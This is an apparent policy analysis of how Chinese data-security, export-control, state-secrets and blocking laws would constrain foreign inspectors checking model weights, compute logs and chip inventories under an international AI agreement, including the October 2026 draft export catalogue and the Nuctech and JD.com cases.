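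Taking notes out of China is riskier than reading records there. The Data Security Law covers records in any form, so a notebook of copied job times is data, and carrying it abroad exports that data. The State Council's regulation covers only electronic data handled or produced through networks, so it might not apply to handwritten notes, but the law's own restrictions on exporting important data still would. An inspector should assume that notes reproducing important data need the same approval as an electronic file.

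An inspector's memory is not a record, so if the inspector wrote a report from memory after returning home, the Chinese company would not have sent anything abroad. But the law also applies to data handling outside China that harms China's national security, and a report that disclosed enough detail might qualify. The Cyberspace Administration said in an interview that remote access is an export, so it could presumably clarify the status of on-site reading and notes in the same way, without new legislation.

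## Export-controlled AI technology

China's technology export rules cover know-how, which an inspector can acquire without taking any of the records covered by its data rules. The main instrument is the technology export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not transfer abroad or may transfer only with a licence. In October 2026 the government proposed adding much of the technology that goes into a frontier model.

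The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. The July 2025 version added battery manufacturing technologies, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*). The catalogue already covered some AI technology before 2026. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US assets.

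### The draft of 16 October 2026

The two ministries published the draft as Announcement 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

The comment period closed on 15 November. The proposed bans and licence requirements are not binding until the ministries issue a final catalogue. The thresholds could change, because the ministries invited comments on them. The draft also came with a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day.

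The distinction between "prohibited" and "restricted" technology matters to an inspector because a company can apply for an export licence only for restricted technology. Under the technology import and export regulations, the company must first apply for a letter of intent, which the Ministry of Commerce has 30 working days to grant or refuse. The company may not negotiate in substance with the foreign side until it has that letter. The licence itself can take another 15 working days, for a total of up to nine weeks, plus any secrecy review.

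Explaining its reasons to journalists in answers reproduced by the news site ITHome, the Ministry of Commerce said that technology such as AI that writes malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. The ministry wants AI to remain under human control, says it followed international practice, and denies aiming the measures at any country. In a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors called the draft "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries in which China has a growing edge.

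Both explanations are plausible, but they have different implications for inspections. If the controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, an agreement limiting those capabilities would serve the same purpose, and the ministry's answers do call for international dialogue on loss of control. If the controls are meant to protect a commercial lead, American inspectors would be among the last people China would want to receive the technology.

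### Which models the draft would cover

The draft would restrict the "core technology" of certain large models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, lists what this includes: weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for speeding up training and use. A model falls under this item if it meets any one of three tests:

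- its training took at least 10^26 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights
- it has "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten

The third test is by far the loosest. A model can qualify through its overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other measures. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but does not name any. Rankings differ and change often, so a company could need a licence one month and not the next. The ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether the interim registration duty covers their technology, and a cautious company would presumably assume it does.

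Press accounts differ on how training data affect whether a model is restricted. The Straits Times says the restriction covers models that were trained on important data and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a huge model trained without important data would not be restricted. In their analysis of the draft annex, Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate ground for restriction. So does Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Southern Window.

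The exceptions show that the important data item is a separate ground. A model trained on important data is exempt from that item if the data were lawfully public. It is also exempt if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that they did not substantially improve core research capability in their field, the company took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce them in its output. The law firm notes that these exceptions apply only to the important data item and do not exempt a model from the three tests. That would make no sense if important data were a condition of the tests.

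Training on core data would put a model on the prohibited list.

| Ground | Proposed treatment | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | Restricted | None known as of 20 October 2026 |
| 2 trillion parameters | Restricted | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Global top ten | Restricted | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Rong; others depending on the ranking |
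| Trained on important data | Restricted, with exceptions | Depends on each company's training data |
| Trained on core data | Prohibited | Depends on each company's training data |

ChinaTalk takes the figures for the first two rows from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test is more demanding for China because its companies are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for any one task, which keeps the operation count low. But companies can also choose their parameter counts, and ChinaTalk expects that some might aim just below 2 trillion.

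Most of the models in the table have published weights, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. Rong therefore expects the draft to have little practical effect on the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu, is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

The exemption does not cover everything an inspector would need. ChinaTalk points out that publishing a model's weights does not publish the code that trained it or the systems that prepared its data. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but the code needed to rerun its training would still count as core technology.

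### Agents, chips and computing clusters

The draft has separate tests for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Rong reports that an agent technology would need a licence if, for example, it could break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete those steps with a 90% success rate. Another test covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would be on the prohibited list.

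AI for cyberattacks and for generating malicious code would also be prohibited, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. This could complicate a safety agreement, because an inspector who asked how a company had trained a model to write malware would be asking about technology that the company could not share even with a licence. Watching the finished model attempt a test would be less difficult, since its output need not reveal how the company built it.

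The draft restricts design technology for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, or with 2.5D or 3D packaging, which places chips side by side on a shared base or stacks them. It also covers the design of certain advanced memory chips. The ministry says products made with controlled technology fall outside the restrictions. An inspector who learns that a rack holds 500 chips of a certain type would also learn little about how to design one.

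The four AI fields in Announcement 48 are large models, agents, information processing and computing clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. According to Rong, the prohibited list includes no chip or cluster technology, so a company could at least apply for a licence to explain how its cluster works. An inspector might need that explanation to judge whether a site could run a forbidden training job, even if counting the chips required no licence.

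### Online services and automatic licences

The ministry says letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting the model's technology. Running a lightweight version on the user's own device would not count either. If a Chinese company kept its model on servers in China, inspectors in Washington could therefore send it test questions without a technology licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the exemption covers only the service. Any controlled documents or model files the company supplied with it would need separate assessment, and the data rules would still apply.

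Sending the weights abroad for a foreign customer to run would be an export, even if the Chinese company kept all its intellectual property rights. This would count against an inspection design in which the company sends its model to a neutral data centre in a third country for testing. Putting a restricted model on the company's own servers abroad would also be an export, but it could qualify for an automatic licence.

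The ministry plans automatic licences in several other cases, including joint research that uses foreign resources, chip fabrication abroad and work on international standards. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) adds that companies could get them for publishing future models. The ministry did not include inspection among the cases it described. Adding it would be fairly natural, and the two ministries could do so without new legislation when they revise the catalogue.

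They might find it easier to do this for an international body. The ministry promises extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, need for building capacity, sharing technology and making rules together. Inspectors working for that organisation could perhaps claim to be helping to make rules, which would be harder for a team from the US Department of Commerce.

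### The interim registration

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology in the draft, including exports already under way. Registration is not a licence, and it ends when the revised catalogue takes effect. The announcement gives four triggers:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
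- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller outside China
- anything else that the ministry specifies by notice or similar means

The third trigger follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta that December. Chinese authorities had to use their powers over foreign investment to prohibit the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. ChinaTalk argues that export control would now give the authorities a more direct way to stop a similar sale.

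An inspection does not meet any of the first three triggers, because the inspector would not own, license or control anything. The fourth could be used to cover inspections at short notice.

According to ChinaTalk, the registration form requires the recipient, the technology's code, its user and end use, and its secrecy grade. A company that enters a grade is telling the ministry that the technology is classified, and would then also need the approvals for giving state secrets to foreigners. The form also covers exports made without a contract. This may refer to publishing code or sharing it within a corporate group, according to ChinaTalk, but it would also fit an inspection, since nothing is sold.

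### Showing technology to a foreigner inside China

Whether an inspector's visit counts as an export depends on which law applies. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the technology import and export regulations. The regulations define an export as a transfer of technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The ministry used the same geographical test in October, when it said the core question was whether restricted technology moves from China to abroad.

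An inspector who reads source code on site in China is probably not exporting it under these regulations, because the inspector has not yet moved anything abroad and an inspection is hard to describe as trade or investment. However, an official could stretch "technical cooperation" to include an inspection.

The technology rules are stricter than the data rules about what an inspector remembers after going home. Those memories are not data records, but they may well count as technology, because the regulations cover the transfer of technical secrets and the provision of technical services, neither of which requires a document. If an engineer explained to an American official how the company keeps a very large training run stable, the ministry could argue that the company had transferred a technical secret abroad. That argument would be much weaker if the official had seen only a chip count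 or a test score.

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers transfers of controlled items from China to other countries. It also covers Chinese citizens and organisations providing controlled items to foreign organisations or individuals, even if the items don't cross the border. Showing a controlled chip design to an American in Shanghai would fit that wording.

The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement 62 of October 2025, on rare earth technology, defined exports to include providing the technology to foreign organisations and individuals inside China, and mentioned exhibition, testing, teaching and consulting as ways of doing so. China suspended the announcement for a year that November, during a trade truce with the United States. If the same definition applied to AI technology, it would almost certainly cover something a foreign inspector needs to do the job.

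The Export Control Law mainly applies to items on its own control lists, such as the list of dual-use items (civilian and military). Adding a technology to the export catalogue does not put it on those lists. But a catch-all clause also requires a company to apply for a licence if it knows, or the authorities tell it, that an unlisted technology may endanger national security and interests. The ministry could therefore stop a company from showing its training code to an inspector by sending it a notice. A company's lawyers would want written clearance under both sets of rules, even for a visit in which nothing left the building.

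American law raises the same problem for Chinese inspectors. US export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce also barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a trade bulletin published that month by the city of Shenzhen. By early July the department had withdrawn its export control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a later issue. The order showed how quickly Washington could shut out foreign inspectors if an agreement did not prevent it.

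Inspectors could avoid needing access to a data centre by meeting Chinese engineers outside China, but Chinese authorities would probably resist this too. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that they were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. An engineer who explained a controlled training method to a foreign inspector in Geneva would still be providing it to a foreigner, and the Export Control Law makes no exception for conversations abroad.

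## Would model weights, compute logs and chip inventories be protected?

No Chinese authority has publicly ruled on whether an AI company's model weights, compute log or chip inventory is a state secret, so the ratings below are inferences from the rules. They assume a private company that has an unreleased frontier model, serves only commercial customers and does no secret work for the state.

| | Model weights | Compute log | Chip inventory |
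|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | Possible: officials could argue that a leak would weaken China's technological position | Unlikely: the jobs are commercial | Unlikely: the equipment is for commercial use |
| Work secret | Unlikely: officials would rarely hold a copy | Possible: a regulator may hold a copy | Possible: a regulator may hold a copy |
| Important data | Possible: Beijing's list mentions foundation model data | Possible: Beijing's reference rules mention operating data for important systems | Possible: the list may reveal the share of domestic chips |
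| Controlled technology | Likely, if the October 2026 draft takes effect and the model is very large or highly ranked | Unlikely: it shows when jobs ran, which does not teach anyone to build a model | Unlikely: it does not explain how to make a chip |
| Ordinary trade secret | Likely: their value depends on rivals not having them | Likely: it reveals customers and research plans | Possible: rivals would gain less from it |

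Trade secrecy is the protection most likely to apply to model weights, compute logs and chip inventories, but it would obstruct an inspector least, because the owner of a trade secret can agree to show it. The draft *Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2025), from China's market regulator, cover non-public information that has commercial value and that its owner has taken steps to protect. Their examples include algorithms, data and computer programs, as well as customers' names and trading habits, which a compute log could reveal. A company could show all of this to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, but its consent would not be enough for state secrets or controlled technology.

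In practice, officials may see commercial and state interests as overlapping. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. A company that objected to inspection on commercial grounds could expect some sympathy from the ministries.

### Model weights

Published weights are the easiest case. The *Provisions on Secrecy in Science and Technology* (2015), issued by the science ministry and the secrecy administration, forbid officials to classify technology that is already public in China or abroad. Published weights cannot be a trade secret either, and the draft export catalogue exempts them. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the catalogue becomes final, which would make more weights public.

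An inspector can download a published model without official approval, but the model inside the company may differ from it because companies often keep training a model after its release. The exemptions do not cover the later version, and the Ministry of Commerce would decide whether showing it to an inspector required a licence.

An unreleased frontier model at a private company is a harder case, and it matters more to an agreement. Under the 2015 provisions, technology should be secret if it affects national security and interests and a leak could reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology. A frontier model comes close to fitting that description. The provisions also protect key "parameters". The Chinese word, 参数, is the usual one for the numbers inside an AI model, though in 2015 it presumably meant the settings of an industrial process.

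The secrecy administration's 2025 provisions bar officials from classifying trade secrets. They are newer than the science provisions, but no published rule explains how the two apply together. How a model's weights are treated would probably depend largely on whether the model came from a state science project. Officials are supposed to consider classification when they approve such a project, and again when they evaluate and accept the results. A company that pays for its own training run does not have to go through these stages, so its weights would probably remain a trade secret unless someone asked for them to be classified.

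If someone did ask, the ministry responsible for the company's field would normally decide, or the province's science and technology department if there were no such ministry. The 2015 provisions reserve the top grade for technology whose loss would do especially serious harm. A central ministry can approve disclosure to foreigners of technology graded "secret" or "confidential", while a provincial department can approve it only for the "confidential" grade. The main secrecy law no longer names the approving body, so the provisions are useful guidance, although they predate the law's 2024 revision.

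Travel restrictions suggest that some employers or officials already treat private AI research as close to secret. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, top researchers have had to hand over their passports because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The State Secrets Law similarly requires people in secret posts to get approval before they leave China.

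But the reported reason does not distinguish between the two kinds of secret. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that it was unclear whether DeepSeek or the authorities had imposed the travel restrictions there. A passport policy also does not classify a model, so it is weak evidence about the weights themselves.

Even if nobody classified the weights, the company might need an export licence to share them. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. All of these would exceed the draft catalogue's size threshold.

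### Models adapted for the armed forces

A model adapted for the Chinese armed forces is much more likely to be a state secret. The military body that ordered the work would normally set the secrecy grade based on the model's purpose and the data that went into it.

If engineers trained a published model further on classified maintenance manuals, the new weights would probably be secret too, though the original model would remain public. Derivative classification covers records that compile classified material, but no published rule specifies whether weights "compile" their training data. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from that data, so a cautious official would probably assume that weights do compile it.

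If the adapted model were an agent for national defence, the draft catalogue would also prohibit the export of its core technology. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who say the revision is necessary for national security and will not impede technological exchange. Their reassurance about exchange would not help an inspector who asked about a defence agent.

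Military links could therefore give an AI company a lawful reason to withhold some of its records from inspectors. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party has an annex on Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, and the cyberspace force of the People's Liberation Army. The report also describes the weights of Zhipu's newest open model as publicly available. Secret military work at a company would not make its public models secret, but secrecy could cover a model adapted for that work, the data used to adapt it, and perhaps the log of the computing jobs that produced it.

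A company might be reluctant to rely on this ground because it would have to admit to a military contract. The United States has already placed Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Other companies would have reason to avoid the same treatment and might cite the data or export rules instead.

The government might place a forbidden training run under a military contract, which would let the developer lawfully refuse to show inspectors the compute log. An agreement that exempted military work would be easy to evade in this way, but one that covered it would require inspectors to see some of China's best-protected records.

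### The logs of a commercial cloud

The State Secrets Law forbids storing or processing state secrets on an unclassified computer system. Under the 2024 regulations, a classified system must pass a test by an approved body and then a review by a secrecy administration at city level or above before it is used. For a commercial cloud with government customers, protection therefore depends mainly on which system ran the government's jobs.

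Jobs that ran on the ordinary cloud should not have involved state secrets. An operator that withheld the whole compute log as a state secret would be implying that a customer had broken the law, or that the site also contained a classified system. An inspector could reasonably ask which was the case, and the secrecy administration could answer without revealing what the jobs were.

The log can be sensitive even if the jobs were not secret. For example, an entry might show that a provincial police department used 400 chips every night for a month. That could suggest a large investigation was under way, though it would not reveal the contents of any document. Under the 2025 provisions, the entry should not inherit secrecy from a classified case unless it summarises, compiles or elaborates on the case. A bare record of times and chips probably does none of these. The police department might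 still treat its copy of the cloud company's bill as a work secret and ask the company to withhold the log entry.

The department would decide about its own entries, and the cloud company would have to judge whether the log as a whole was important data. The inspector could receive a log with lawful gaps. At the 10,000-chip site in the earlier example, a forbidden run needed 2 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours. If government jobs used 28% of the site's chip time and the operator withheld all their entries, the inspector could not rule out the run.

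### Chip inventories

State money does not by itself make a computing hub's chip list secret. If a city-owned company rents out the chips to start-ups, its list is much like a private company's, but a city department that runs the hub itself could treat the list as a work secret.

An inspector would have a stronger case for seeing a chip inventory if a public tender notice had lawfully published the number and type of chips, because only details such as serial numbers and exact locations would be left to protect. The chips themselves could be secret if they were part of a classified machine, because the 2024 regulations protect components that involve state secrets. An ordinary commercial chip in an ordinary server would not meet that condition.

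#### Chips obtained despite US export controls

Some inventories might reveal chips a company had obtained despite US export controls. The company and its suppliers could then face US penalties, and the Chinese government could face embarrassing questions. Serial numbers would be the most damaging, since the manufacturer might be able to trace each chip to its original buyer. But an inspector would want the serial numbers to make sure nobody had counted the same chip at two sites.

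No published Chinese rule makes a company's chip inventory secret. To classify it, an official would have to argue that disclosure would harm the state's economic or diplomatic interests, not just the company's business. An official could make that argument. The 2025 provisions list several things that officials may not classify, but evidence of wrongdoing is not among them. Even if it were, a breach of American export rules is not necessarily a breach of Chinese law.

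Unless a sector list already covered the matter, a state body such as the industry ministry could propose a secrecy grade and send it to the secrecy administration for a decision. But a question this political would probably go to the central leadership. The company could also refuse, citing trade secrecy, and the government would have little reason to overrule it until an agreement protected Chinese buyers from penalties.

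#### A data centre beside a military site

Inspectors' visits to a data centre near a naval base might be restricted, even though the location does not make the data centre's chip list secret. Since 2024, the State Secrets Law has required tighter secrecy around classified military facilities, and the 2024 regulations require the authorities to work with the military to find and remove risks in those areas.

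China has published most of one relevant sector list, the *Catalogue of State Secrets in Surveying and Geographic Information* (2020). It covers national topographic maps of closed military zones at a scale of 1:10,000 or finer, and overhead images of those zones that are accurate to within 10 metres. At least two entries are blank in the published version, so a company that reads the list cannot be sure what else is secret.

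These entries concern maps and overhead images, so a photograph of a server rack would not fall under them, though a camera on the roof might be a problem. The authorities would want to know whether the base was visible from the inspector's route, through the windows or to the inspector's equipment. The local secrecy administration and the military would probably settle this together, and could change the route or cover the windows. If the data centre stood inside the military zone, the authorities responsible for the zone would also have to approve entry.

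### The argument that everything would be classified

A pessimist could argue that these distinctions hardly matter, because China would classify everything an inspector wanted to see. The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI affects China's national security and interests.
2. Leaking any detailed record about it could harm them.
3. Officials can classify any record whose leak could do such harm.
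4. Harmless records can become secret when someone combines them, and inspectors have to combine records.
5. Officials who are unsure will choose secrecy, because a leak could cost them more than excessive caution.

It is hard to dispute that frontier AI affects national security and interests. The Ministry of Commerce said so when it proposed the new export controls, and the 2015 provisions treat a loss of scientific competitiveness as a harm to the state.

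The claim that any detailed record would do harm is much weaker. Chinese companies have published the weights of several of their most capable models, with official encouragement. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If the weights of advanced models were always state secrets, the government would hardly have encouraged companies to publish them.

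China's industry ministry also publishes national totals for computing power. These are less useful as evidence because they do not show which chips are at which site. They do show that officials are willing to disclose some facts about the country's computing capacity, including some they can only get by adding up records from many places.

Officials can't lawfully classify whatever records they like. They must follow the classification procedure and, under the 2025 provisions, classify as little as possible. But outsiders can't enforce these limits, and a superior body that thinks a record should have been secret can classify it directly. The limits may therefore offer little protection in a dispute.

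The rule on combined data is the most serious part of the argument. A database showing every large Chinese data centre, with its chips, location and jobs, would be much more useful to a foreign military planner than any one entry in it. But the combined data must meet the definition of a state secret, and the published rules do not make every record in a secret collection secret. The chip count for a shopping company's data centre could remain an ordinary business record even if the national database were classified. The rule is therefore a greater obstacle to the inspectorate compiling data and taking it out of China than to its visiting one site.

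The last step is a prediction about how officials behave, and it is a good one as long as they have no clear instructions. If the central leadership ordered an official to release agreed records, refusing, rather than releasing them, could harm the official's career.

The argument is wrong about current law, because much of what an inspector wants is either public or an ordinary trade secret. But it is a fairly convincing forecast of how local officials would respond to an inspector who arrived without firm backing from Beijing.

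### What officials could decide later

The Chinese government could change many of these answers once it expected an agreement, mostly without new legislation. The secrecy administration, with the responsible ministry, could add the weights of certain models to a sector's list of state secrets. Regional or sector authorities could designate compute logs as important data.

Officials were considering tighter protection well before the November talks. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that participants in meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had discussed new limits on exports and tougher penalties under China's national security law for stealing AI technology. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the draft catalogue three months later made its account of export limits more credible. ChinaTalk thinks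 the registration system that came with the draft will give Beijing better data for deciding what to license. The ministry should also learn from the secrecy grades on the registration forms how many AI companies claim to hold classified technology.

The 2024 regulations require an organisation to classify a secret when the secret arises. If officials classified a year-old compute log in the week before an inspection, they would have to explain why nobody had done so earlier. The decision could still stand, because the regulations allow officials to correct mistakes. But inspectors could reasonably treat the timing as a warning sign, especially if the company's older logs had stayed unclassified.

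The government could also declassify information quickly. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, when a state body officially publishes a matter it had been keeping secret, the publication counts as declassification. China could therefore declassify an agreed list of its large data centres and their chip counts by publishing it. But a government willing to show its chip counts to a small group of inspectors might not want to show them to the world.

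## Rules against answering foreign authorities, and the treaty exceptions

A blocking rule is a legal provision that forbids giving information to a foreign authority without the home government's approval. At least four Chinese statutes contain one, and since April 2026 the Ministry of Justice has also been able to forbid cooperation with a particular foreign investigation. Whether a blocking rule applies depends more on who asks for a record than on how sensitive the record is, so an AI company could need approval to show a foreign inspector a chip count that no official considers secret, important or controlled.

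### The four statutes

| Rule | Who must obey it | What it forbids without approval | Who can approve | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Organisations and individuals in China | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | "Competent authorities", not named | 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 5 million if the consequences are serious; up to 500,000 for each responsible person |
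| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Anyone who decides how to use personal information | Giving personal information stored in China to the same bodies | "Competent authorities", not named | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct the breach; in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and up to 1 million for each responsible person |
| Securities Law, Article 177 | All organisations and individuals | Sending documents about securities business abroad | The securities regulator and other relevant central departments | No specific fine |
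| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 | Institutions, organisations and individuals in China | Giving foreign countries evidence or other help with criminal cases | The competent authority for that kind of help | No specific fine |

Article 36 is the rule most likely to affect an AI inspection, because it applies to ordinary data as well as important data. It covers only data stored in China, so a company could still answer questions about a log it lawfully kept in Singapore.

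The article requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under Chinese law and treaties, or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, but it does not specify which authority is competent. A request for compute logs might fall under the authority of the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry or both. Unless an agreement named the authority, a company could get approval from one and later learn that it should have asked the other.

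Article 41 has similar wording for information about identifiable people. A compute log often shows which engineer submitted each job. If the company replaced the names with codes but could still match the codes to people, the law would still cover the log. Destroying the means of matching them would solve the legal problem, but the inspector could not then find the engineer behind a suspicious job and ask for an interview.

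Article 177 also bars foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China. This would rarely affect an AI inspector, except perhaps one who wanted to compare a listed company's chip purchases with its auditor's papers.

The criminal assistance law would matter if inspection findings could become evidence in court. If an inspector saw the serial numbers of smuggled chips and American prosecutors then asked the Chinese company for the full list, the company could not lawfully supply it without consent. An agreement could avoid much of this problem by barring the use of inspection findings in prosecutions, though American prosecutors would probably object.

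### Whether a treaty inspector is "law enforcement"

Articles 36 and 41 apply only to foreign "judicial or law enforcement" bodies, and neither law defines the phrase. An AI inspector is clearly not a court, but the Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, covers much more than police work. Chinese officials also use it for the work of market regulators and environmental inspectors, who can enter a company's premises and fine it.

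There is a good argument that treaty inspectors are different. They would check whether a state was keeping its promises and would have no power to punish a company. If they found a breach, the governments would have to deal with it. Inspectors from an international body could also argue that they do not work for any foreign country.

The argument is weaker for a team from the US Department of Commerce, which enforces American export controls. A Chinese company could reasonably fear that an inspector's notes would end up in an enforcement file. No Chinese authority has publicly settled the point, so the company's lawyers would probably ask for approval either way.

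### Nuctech's plea in the EU court

Companies have invoked these articles against a foreign regulator. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission acted under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate whether support from non-EU governments distorts competition in Europe. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. Nuctech's subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China.

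The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision and the resulting requests. They argued that compliance could break Articles 36 and 41 and China's rules on data exports and state secrets. The court's president refused in August 2024 (*Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission*). His main reason was that disclosure would break these Chinese laws only if it was unauthorised. The companies had not shown that they or their parent had applied for authorisation, or that any Chinese authority had refused it.

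They had also not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, explained why Chinese law should bind a European subsidiary, or suggested another way to supply the information lawfully. The president wrote that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's law to escape EU rules.

Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) says that, in the court's view, Chinese law is no valid reason to refuse. This is a little too strong, because the order was provisional and left open what would happen if a company could produce a written refusal from Beijing. The main case was still open in mid-2026, according to *FSR and Nuctech*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. At a hearing that April, Nuctech told the judges that it had handed over digital information "under duress" despite the risk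 of breaking the Data Security Law (Crofts, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid*, 2026).

An AI agreement could adopt the president's test. A Chinese company that withheld a record would have to show that it had applied for approval and produce the authority's written answer. Inspectors could then tell whether the law prevented disclosure or the company was using it as an excuse.

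The Commission, however, has leverage that AI inspectors might lack. Geopolitechs describes a series of EU trade cases in which Chinese banks withheld loan files, citing confidentiality rules. In a case on coated paper around 2010, the Commission replaced the missing figures with higher interest rates from elsewhere, including Taiwan, and concluded that the Chinese companies had received large subsidies. The companies challenged this in the EU courts and lost. Such an assumption could cost the companies money because the Commission could recommend extra duties on their paper. An AI inspectorate could likewise assume that unexplained chips were being used for forbidden work, but this would have little effect unless the agreement attached a penalty to it.

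### The 2026 regulations on foreign jurisdiction

In April 2026 the State Council made it easier for Chinese companies to prove that their government objected to a foreign request. The *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, let the State Council's "rule-of-law department" investigate whether a foreign measure is improper and announce its finding. Squire Patton Boggs, an American law firm, identifies this department as the Ministry of Justice.

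The ministry must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. Nobody may carry out an improper measure or help others do so. A Chinese company with a special need to comply can apply for permission, explaining its reasons and exactly what it wants to do.

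The Ministry of Commerce's 2021 blocking rules apply only when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country, for example when American sanctions deter a Chinese bank from dealing with Iran. They would not cover an inspection of a Chinese data centre. The 2026 regulations have no such limit, and *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益* (2026), a Chinese commentary published on Huanqiu, says they extend to data security and judicial assistance.

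The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, explains that the authorities can also put foreign organisations and individuals on a "malicious entity list" if they promote or take part in an improper measure. The authorities can then refuse them entry, deport them, freeze their assets in China or forbid people in China to send them data. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) adds that the regulations provide for damages claims and administrative liability.

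It would be hard to argue that an inspection China had agreed to violated international law. The regulations also let governments settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction by treaty or consultation. The danger for inspectors would be requests made outside the agreement. For example, if a company refused to show them its Beijing compute logs, the US government might use American law to demand the same logs from the company's subsidiary in California. China's Ministry of Justice could then forbid the company to answer.

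### The findings on Nuctech and JD.com

The ministry first used its new power on 15 May 2026, a month after the Nuctech hearing. It found that the EU's cross-border inquiries to Chinese entities in that case were improper. Geopolitechs argues that a Chinese company can now say that its government has formally prohibited compliance, whereas before it had to make the argument alone. But Geopolitechs doubts that EU courts will back down.

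The second finding, on 19 August, concerned the e-commerce company JD.com. In May the Commission had opened an in-depth investigation into JD.com's US$2.5 billion bid for the German electronics retailer Ceconomy, according to The Business Times' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe*. The Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies might have helped JD.com raise its offer or would later help Ceconomy expand. JD.com said it was paying with private bank loans and its own cash.

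Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) presents China's announcement as targeting the whole investigation. The announcement, which a Shenzhen government trade bulletin reproduces in Chinese, covers only the "relevant cross-border investigation practices" directed at Chinese entities, so JD.com could presumably still discuss its European business with the Commission.

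In both cases, the ministry objected that the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. It could easily make the same complaint about an AI inspector. A complete compute log is broad, and a company would consider most of it unnecessary. The complaint would be harder to make against an agreement that listed each type of record and explained why inspectors needed it.

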